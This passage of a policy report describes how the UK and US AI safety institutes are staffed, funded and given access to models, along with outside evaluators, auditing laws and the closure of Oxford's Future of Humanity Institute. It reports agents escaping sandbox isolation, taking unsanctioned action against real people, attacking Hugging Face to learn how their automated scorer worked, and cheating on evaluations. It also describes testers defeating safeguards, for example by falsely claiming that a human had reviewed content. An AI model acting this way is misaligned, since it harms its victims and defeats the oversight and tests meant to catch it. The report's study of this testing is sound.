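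Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, adds that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security. He argues that this provides a justification for secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

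The British arrangement looks healthier, since the government announced it in public documents and the prime minister released a worrying letter from his own scientists. However, the letter suited Burnham. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Evidence of danger helps him make the case for it. A harder test of the arrangement would be a finding that embarrassed him, such as a serious fault in an AI system his government had just bought.

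That conflict could arise because the prime minister's office also contains a new AI Taskforce, whose job is to use AI to improve public services and increase growth. AISI shares an office with a unit that wants people to adopt AI faster, much as CAISI shares a department with officials who promote American business. A published right to release findings without the prime minister's approval would give AISI some protection, and it would be easier to get from Burnham now than from an unfriendly successor.

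### Preparing for moments of attention

Governments tend to act on AI in bursts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that long lulls end when capabilities increase and something frightens people. AISI's extra money came two days after the PHP shutdowns. The annual budget was due that week, so the shutdowns may not have caused the increase, but they can't have made it harder to defend.

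An institute should therefore have a costed plan ready before the next incident. Obernolte had a willing committee in June, and a frightening example followed in July, but he could not say exactly what CAISI would do with $100 million. The plan might set out three budgets, listing the staff, compute and tests each would buy and the risks that would go unexamined at the lower levels. It should also ask for legal and publishing protections that are hard to win in quieter times, because emergency funding can disappear when press coverage fades.

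### Early signs that support is failing

CAISI's troubles became visible months before reports of its informal link to the White House. A funder or board member could check for the following signs every quarter:

- **The top job stays empty.** A gap of a few weeks is normal. A gap of several months, with an acting head who has another full-time job, suggests that nobody senior is pressing for an appointment.
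- **Public information disappears.** Deleted pages about testing agreements are a warning, particularly when officials give no reason.
- **Reports stop.** Members of Congress were asking about CAISI's silence by August, after a halt in June. A published timetable would let outsiders notice a missing report within days.
- **Duties grow faster than regular funding.** CAISI's annual appropriation stayed at $10 million while models improved enormously. One-off grants and loans can hide this problem for a year or two.
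- **Reporting lines change informally.** If no public document says who can give the institute orders, nobody can hold that person responsible for a suppressed finding.
- **Officials consult the institute too late.** Its leaders may still give briefings, but they learn of important decisions from the news.
- **The institute's purpose becomes unclear.** Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if companies are also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators.
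- **Experienced people leave together.** Several departures soon after a reorganisation mean more than the same number spread over a year.

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. AISI had a frozen budget, a reorganisation and the loss of a key adviser within about six months, yet it ended the year with more money and the prime minister's attention. CAISI showed at least five of the signs between April and November. An institute's supporters should be talking to legislators before three or four signs appear together, because a hearing or a budget amendment takes months to arrange.

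## Building a technical institute inside government

Finding people who can test a frontier model takes longer than announcing an institute. Britain's taskforce spent four months building its first team before it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. AISI reported 23 new researchers by February 2024 and a technical team of more than 30 by that May. The team has since passed 100. AISI was able to hire them by winning exceptions to civil service rules on pay and recruitment, while remaining part of the civil service.

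### Hiring and pay

AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to a civil service base salary. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff receive it in their normal pay and can spend it as they like. AISI's job advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* offered a post at any of five levels.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280 to £39,280 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
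| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is more than half of total pay. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to each person's pension but nothing on the allowance, so a pound of allowance costs the government less than a pound of base pay. Staff get a smaller pension than they would if all their pay were base salary. A later government would probably also find an allowance easier to cut than a salary.

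The advert places the post outside the usual pay framework for the government's digital and data specialists, but £145,000 is still a small fraction of what some AISI staff could earn elsewhere. Many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a government "tour of duty", according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI attracts them with early access to models, freedom from product deadlines and a chance to influence governments.

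Ordinary recruitment rules can also keep specialists out. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind applications and standard interview panels can make rare technical talent harder to identify. These practices are meant to make hiring fair, but a safety researcher's best evidence of skill is often a paper or a piece of code with their name on it. Rigid promotion structures then frustrate some of the specialists who are hired.

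AISI has relaxed some of these rules. It piloted "Class Approvals", which Wallich says allow faster hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including a conversation with AISI's leaders. Applicants for other posts no longer have to fit their answers into a set format. AISI still promises in its advert to select on merit through open competition, so a government can make these exceptions without abandoning fair hiring. A new institute should agree them with the civil service before it advertises, since good candidates may not wait while officials settle pay scales.

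### Nationality and vetting

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and can sponsor visas, but its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a red team there, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

Security vetting is harder to relax. Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, for more sensitive work, usually requires at least ten. The advertised research post needed Security Clearance, so an expert forecaster who had moved to the UK the year before would probably have been ineligible. Wallich says restrictive vetting can stop such experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

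AISI partly addresses this problem by requiring vetting only for some posts, so newcomers can test models while cleared colleagues handle secret intelligence. But under this arrangement, the person who understands a result best may not be allowed into the meeting where officials discuss it.

### Compute, tools and containment

Testing an AI agent properly can take a lot of compute. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes how capable it appears and how hard a task it can solve, so a test with too low a limit may make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI released a tool called optstop to save money without making this mistake. It stops a test only once the results are precise enough.

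AISI's main software is Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, which it released for free in April 2024. It later added ready-made tests, tools for containing agents and, in June 2026, more of the engineering behind its own work. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world use AISI's tools. Beaumont was AISI's director, so this is the institute's own claim. Still, free software spares a new institute months of engineering.

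The test questions may have to stay secret, because a model that has seen them in training can score well without having the skill. CAISI worked with Scale AI, a company that makes tests and training data for AI, on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have good or bad uses. Scale withheld the data for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem was the partnership's first benchmark and came out in October 2026, 20 months after the partnership was announced, which is a long time in this field.

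An institute also has to confine the models it tests. In April 2026 AISI described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The agent still worked out AISI's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In August AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. On 1 October AISI announced security improvements and acknowledged that more work remained.

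AISI has more money and experience than almost any similar body, yet this still happened. A new institute should therefore build secure test facilities before it accepts models that can attack other computers. It should also decide in advance who can stop a test at night or on weekends.

### What developers share

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to test models before and after release. They also cover joint research and testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In Britain, the government's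 wider agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include promises to work with AISI, according to Beaumont.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. NIST says developers often provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because a model whose safeguards block questions about a weapon may still be able to give instructions for making one. They can then measure what the model could do for a criminal who got past the safeguards, and use the version with safeguards on to measure how hard it is to get past them.

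Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers also received early versions of its classifiers, which detect dangerous content, and could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. This helped them refine an attack step by step. Anthropic also shared documents on the design of its safeguards and on known weaknesses.

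OpenAI gave AISI similar help from May 2025, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains. AISI received "helpful-only" models, which lack certain guardrails, and prototypes of new safeguards. It could read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that AISI could keep attacking.

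AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. However, The Indian Express reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. The researchers can therefore study how a finished model behaves but may struggle to explain where a fault came from.

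### Who may publish

NIST's announcement of the May agreements doesn't mention any right for CAISI to publish its findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the British and American institutes tested o1 together in 2024 and released a technical report. The White House now has a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework's terms are confidential and that neither side has to publish results or disclose that a company took part.

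AISI publishes much more. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. When its red team showed The New York Times how to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, the newspaper agreed not to name the system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents sensitive work in another way, by reporting general trends from two years of tests.

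CAISI's findings can sometimes reach the public through its British partner, AISI. In July 2026, a month after the Trump administration stopped CAISI's reports, AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. They found it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. American officials had little reason to hide that result, so its publication doesn't show that CAISI could release an unwelcome one through AISI.

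### What happens if a developer refuses

No British or American law requires developers to give AISI or CAISI early access to their models. After AISI missed early access to Mythos 5.1, the British government had to rely on diplomacy, including talks at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations. AISI was then able to test Google's Gemini 4 Argon before its wider release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

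Diplomacy worked this time, but a smaller country might not have been able to arrange the meetings. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had said in August that the government would consider requiring tests before deployment if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Until a country has a law requiring such tests, its institute needs a plan for losing access.

An institute without early access to closed models could study open models, which nobody can withhold after their release. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute could therefore use open models to estimate what the best closed models could do roughly half a year earlier. It would miss the newest dangers, but its staff would keep their skills and have tests ready when access returned.

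### What the testing has changed

The two institutes' totals are hard to compare because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and a single model can go through several evaluations. Beaumont reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, while NIST reports more than 40 evaluations by CAISI as of May 2026. Both figures come from the institutes themselves, and neither measures how thorough the tests were.

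Developers' descriptions of faults in their own products are better evidence. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker, but the team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

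OpenAI also credits AISI with more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to product changes and others to extra training for its classifiers. Anthropic reports that government testers got past one of its classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. Another attack hid harmful conversations so well that Anthropic rebuilt the structure of its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. Anthropic does not say which of the two institutes made each discovery.

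These accounts should be read with some caution, because everyone involved benefits from a story of successful cooperation. NIST (2025) later cited the companies' posts as evidence of CAISI's results, but this does not independently confirm them. Some of the faults might have been found anyway, since OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI also points out that AISI's special access revealed some failures that would have been much harder for a real attacker to reach.

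More recent evidence favours AISI. Transformer looked at the system cards (developers' public accounts of a model's tests and limits) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both cards credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have made discoveries in classified work that the cards would omit, but secret findings won't help it much when it asks Congress for money.

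Safeguards have also become harder to break. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But the testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI probably contributed to the improvement, but so did developers' own work and other outside testers, and the figures don't show how much each helped.

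None of these accounts describes either institute stopping or delaying a release. AISI's work did change the safeguards around ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while OpenAI was bringing them to market. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its red-teaming on the released product. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but this finding appeared on 28 September, after the model's release. According to the Society for Computers and Law, developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. An institute can therefore give a developer a strong reason to delay a release but can't force it to.

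Other parts of government use AISI's work. AISI has a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and planned to assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use AI. Wallich says training he developed with a colleague at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants. These examples show demand for AISI's expertise, but they are little evidence that officials made better decisions as a result. The clearest case of influence is still AISI's November letter to Burnham.

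### Strain on the staff

Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* summarises a Financial Times report of September 2026 on stress among people who work on AI. Several AISI employees had taken sick leave because of stress. Sources blamed the intense schedule for testing unreleased models, as well as fear about how quickly AI was spreading and improving. One former employee said believing you work on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Many researchers in the field were leaving, citing exhaustion and doubts about whether their work was safe.

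The evidence comes from unnamed sources, and the summary gives no rate of illness or departure, but it fits other signs of pressure. AISI's careers page now describes its best-known chief scientist and research director as former holders of those posts. CAISI has also lost staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Short testing periods are part of the problem. AISI and OpenAI worked on biological safeguards from May to August 2025 and met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. Three months allows about a dozen weekly rounds, but the American framework's 30-day maximum allows only four. Testers also have to check how a model got its score. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and tracing what an agent did can take many hours.

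Meanwhile, the government keeps giving AISI more to do. AISI must prepare international standards for the G20, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The same specialists may have to write the standards, advise foreign officials and test new models.

A director can reduce the strain by agreeing a minimum testing period with each developer and dropping less important tests when a model arrives late. The final report should list what the team had no time to examine, so that ministers don't mistake a rushed check for a full one. Some work can wait until after release because, according to GovInsider, certain risks appear only when companies and agencies start using a system. If many recruits see the job as a tour of duty, the institute should expect them to leave and have their successors start early enough to learn from them.

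### How many people the budget can support

This estimate uses AISI's real budget and pay, but the other figures are assumptions. A researcher in the middle of level 5 earns £110,000, and the pension contribution adds about £16,000. If payroll tax, recruitment, equipment and secure offices add another £74,000, the researcher costs £200,000 a year.

If compute takes 40% (£24 million) of AISI's current regular budget of £60 million, £36 million remains. If a third of that goes on policy and operations staff, grants and contracts, £24 million is left for technical staff, enough for 120 people. The table shows how this number changes with the cost of compute, and how many technical staff the £66 million of 2025/26 would have supported.

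| Share spent on compute | Technical staff on £66 million | Technical staff on £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 176 | 160 |
| 40% | 132 | 120 |
| 60% | 88 | 80 |

AISI's technical team of just over 100 falls within this range. Its priority access to public computers may reduce the bill but can't eliminate it, because closed models usually run on machines that their developers own or rent.

Seniority also affects how many people the institute can hire. If AISI spent 40% of a £60 million budget on compute, it could afford about 155 people at level 3 but only 100 at level 7. If it raised salaries to £300,000 to compete better with companies, it could afford about 60. That smaller team might find more serious faults, but it could cover fewer risks at once and would suffer more from each departure.

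On the same assumptions, the extra £120 million promised in October would pay for another 80 technical staff if the government spread it over three years. AISI has added a net total of roughly 33 technical staff a year since 2023, so it would need almost two and a half years to fill the new posts at that pace. In the meantime it could spend some of the money on compute, better containment and outside contractors, provided the contracts were short enough to leave money for the staff when it found them.

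## Using outside evaluators and auditors

An institute that can't fill its posts quickly can hire outside evaluators and auditors, as developers already do. Evaluators test models, while auditors check whether a company's controls exist and work as it claims. Some organisations do both. Evaluators and auditors get work in one of three ways: a developer commissions them for a particular task, a developer gives them an ongoing role inside the company, or a state licenses them and companies hire from its list.

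| | Commissioned by the developer | Embedded by agreement | Licensed by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the developer, though some evaluators refuse fees | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | Usually the company under audit |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer | The developer | Usually the company, from the state's list |
| Who sees the report | The developer, and the public if the developer agrees | The developer, and the public after redactions | The company, and anyone the law names |
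| Who can end the arrangement | The developer, by not asking again | The developer, within the terms agreed | The company can change auditor, and the state can withdraw a licence |

The developer normally chooses the tester in all three cases, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

### Commissioned work and the Hugging Face investigation

METR's early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI were informal trials with no firm commitments on access, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

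Investigating the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much harder. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, were helping it assess how its models had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far more than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

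The investigation still changed the account of the agents' goal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described that goal as stealing the answers to a test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the roughly 700 attackers were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers might stop an agent that is trying to copy them, but an agent that studies its scorer may attack any system that assesses it.

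OpenAI controlled much of what the team could examine and report. It set the dates under investigation and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. It could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the team pointed out gaps, it generously invited them back twice with more data.

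In a footnote, METR acknowledges that a report of this kind might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says this worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. This shows that an evaluator that refuses a fee still isn't fully independent, because it relies on the developer for future access.

### Evaluators inside the company

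On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

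Agreeing on the terms of outside review was harder than accepting it in principle. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a later Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models remain off limits.

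Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI in August, but Anthropic doesn't offer them to every evaluator. It is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but have similar rights to publish. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

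Anthropic also bars the evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects secrets, but it also keeps the six evaluators from asking most of their own organisation for a second opinion.

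Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Six people could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that they will miss things, but six people each working 220 days a year provide 1,320 working days, compared with at most 18 on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face attack. They can also follow decisions as the company makes them instead of reconstructing them from records.

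The greater weakness is that Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, seems to accept that voluntary promises aren't enough, since in November he proposed legislation covering embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. A law could require a company to keep its evaluators even after an unwelcome report.

### Licensing and the White House accord

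California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out their terms. Under AB 1405, anyone who conducts or sells a covered AI audit in California must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity, and they may not assess their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

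SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, with criteria by which the state can recognise "Independent Verification Organizations", so buyers can tell them apart from firms that have only registered. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier companies.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but one allows an audit to help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, and may also tempt them to look for the auditor most likely to approve. The laws cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. One such law, SB 53, requires some frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring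 independent audits, assessments*. A test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon would count only if it assessed one of these controls.

OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's complaint that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Illinois has also taken up outside auditing, in SB 315, so states could end up with different rules. A common national standard would be cheaper for companies and easier for auditors to learn, but Congress could take years to agree on one.

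Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors nationally, and California's laws might no longer apply. The draft has no effective date. CAISI would need to spend some of its proposed larger budget on rechecking auditors' work, because a licence granted after a review of paperwork would be weak evidence that an auditor can find a dangerous fault.

The voluntary White House accord is already in place but requires less. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so a company can comply by choosing its own auditor and a fairly easy test.

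### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants over two years, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving 240 under the old one.

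Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant couldn't reward a favourable report. Technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

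Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The improvement was modest, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives while the pollution limits stayed the same. The trial changed the auditors' assignment, pay and checking together, so its results don't separate the effect of each change.

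### What carries over to AI

AI auditing has almost exactly the same conflict of interest, because a developer that chooses its auditor can drop one that finds too much, just as a factory could. Governments could copy the central fund. If the six companies in the White House accord each paid in $5 million a year, for example, the $30 million could buy 12 audits at $2 million each, or two per company. Repeating a fifth of that work with a second team would cost $4.8 million, leaving $1.2 million for administration.

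Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities against legal limits, and another team could repeat the measurements with the same instruments. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure and how much risk is acceptable. A second team could repeat their tests only if the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model and its safeguards. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. A lottery among three or four AI evaluators would send each back to the same developer within a few years, so they would still have some reason to please it.

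The most important difference is access. A Gujarati plant lost most of its influence over the auditor when it stopped choosing and paying, but an AI developer would keep some because it could still decide which records an evaluator saw and how quickly. Central payment therefore needs to come with a legal right to examine models and records. The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants that broke the limits, so they had a reason to cut pollution once auditors told the truth, and an honest AI audit may change much less if nobody can act on it.

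### When to use outside testers

Speed is a strong argument for using outside evaluators. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack four weeks after its team arrived at OpenAI, while California's compulsory register won't start until 2029. Private and non-profit evaluators can also set their own pay, whereas AISI had to win exceptions to civil service rules. Competition could bring in specialists such as SecureBio and give governments alternatives when one evaluator does poor work. But it helps only if evaluators compete on quality, because competing for a developer's approval would reward leniency.

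There isn't much competition among outside evaluators yet. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and now has staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer use at least one qualified independent evaluator. If several choose METR, its blind spots will affect all of them. A government could reduce this risk by paying a second organisation to repeat some of METR's tests, even if it is less experienced at first.

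Outside tests can create dangers of their own, and badly configured ones caused real incidents in 2026. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models, and the theft of an account with access to unreleased models would be far worse. A contract should therefore state who checks the test environment before a run, who can stop the run and who pays for any damage.

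Governments can improve these arrangements without waiting for a licensing law. If a government pays for an evaluation, it can choose the evaluator, receive the full report at the same time as the developer and publish any limits on the evaluator's access. It should also hire the evaluator for several years, so that the evaluator doesn't lose its next contract over one harsh report. Developers could still refuse to take part, but they would be refusing the government, not just a small non-profit.

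## Setting up a university centre

METR, AISI and the developers compete to hire specialists, many of whom trained at universities. A university centre can train more of them and do its own research. But it can fail in ways that an independent non-profit can't, because the university usually employs the centre's staff, holds its money and can close it. Founders should settle what the university will let them do before they accept a large grant.

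### Forms a centre can take

A group around one professor is the quickest kind of centre to start. The professor already has a job, a department and doctoral students, so a donor only has to pay for more researchers. This form suits a subject that no department teaches yet, but the group may end if the professor loses interest in the subject.

A university-wide institute answers to the university's leaders and can bring together lawyers, computer scientists and doctors. One example is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), which opened in 2019. This structure suits questions that cross disciplines, but departments often control permanent posts, so the institute may have to persuade one of them each time it wants to appoint a professor.

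A national network shares public money among institutes in several cities. This is a good way to keep researchers in a country because each institute can recruit around its existing strengths. However, a government may find it politically difficult to close a weak institute.

The state sets a government-backed laboratory's purpose, budget and review dates, and universities compete to host it. This form suits work that needs staff from several universities or a lot of compute. The state can steer the laboratory or close it at a review.

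### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur. It began as a group around one professor in the Faculty of Philosophy. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's final report, Martin's school at Oxford gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and £1.2 million for the next two years. The insurer Amlin added £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for work on risk models.

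At first FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Much of their early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with European Union money. They turned to AI around 2011, and Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought in larger donors. Elon Musk gave £1 million in 2015, according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first decade.

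FHI produced a great deal for its size. Its researchers made existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, into an academic subject. Its administrator became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its AI governance team, started in 2017, became its largest and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that an FHI researcher and two younger scholars helped create a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still use.

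At its peak, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because of the freeze and because the faculty had too few administrators to process new appointments. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

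Sandberg, who had worked at FHI since 2006, blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He recalls that staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. But he admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

Other former staff are more critical of FHI's management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator who went to Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his letter, which later reached the faculty, he criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy,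 and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

The faculty's side is harder to judge because its chair declined to comment and Oxford gave Ough only a general statement. Cherwell's account of FHI's controversies includes a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, which became public about 15 months before FHI closed. The email may have hurt FHI at the end, but it can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. The more likely cause is a mismatch that worsened as FHI grew. The faculty valued papers in philosophy journals, but it was responsible for an institute that was larger than itself and staffed mostly by non-philosophers.

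### Berkeley's centre and Canada's institutes

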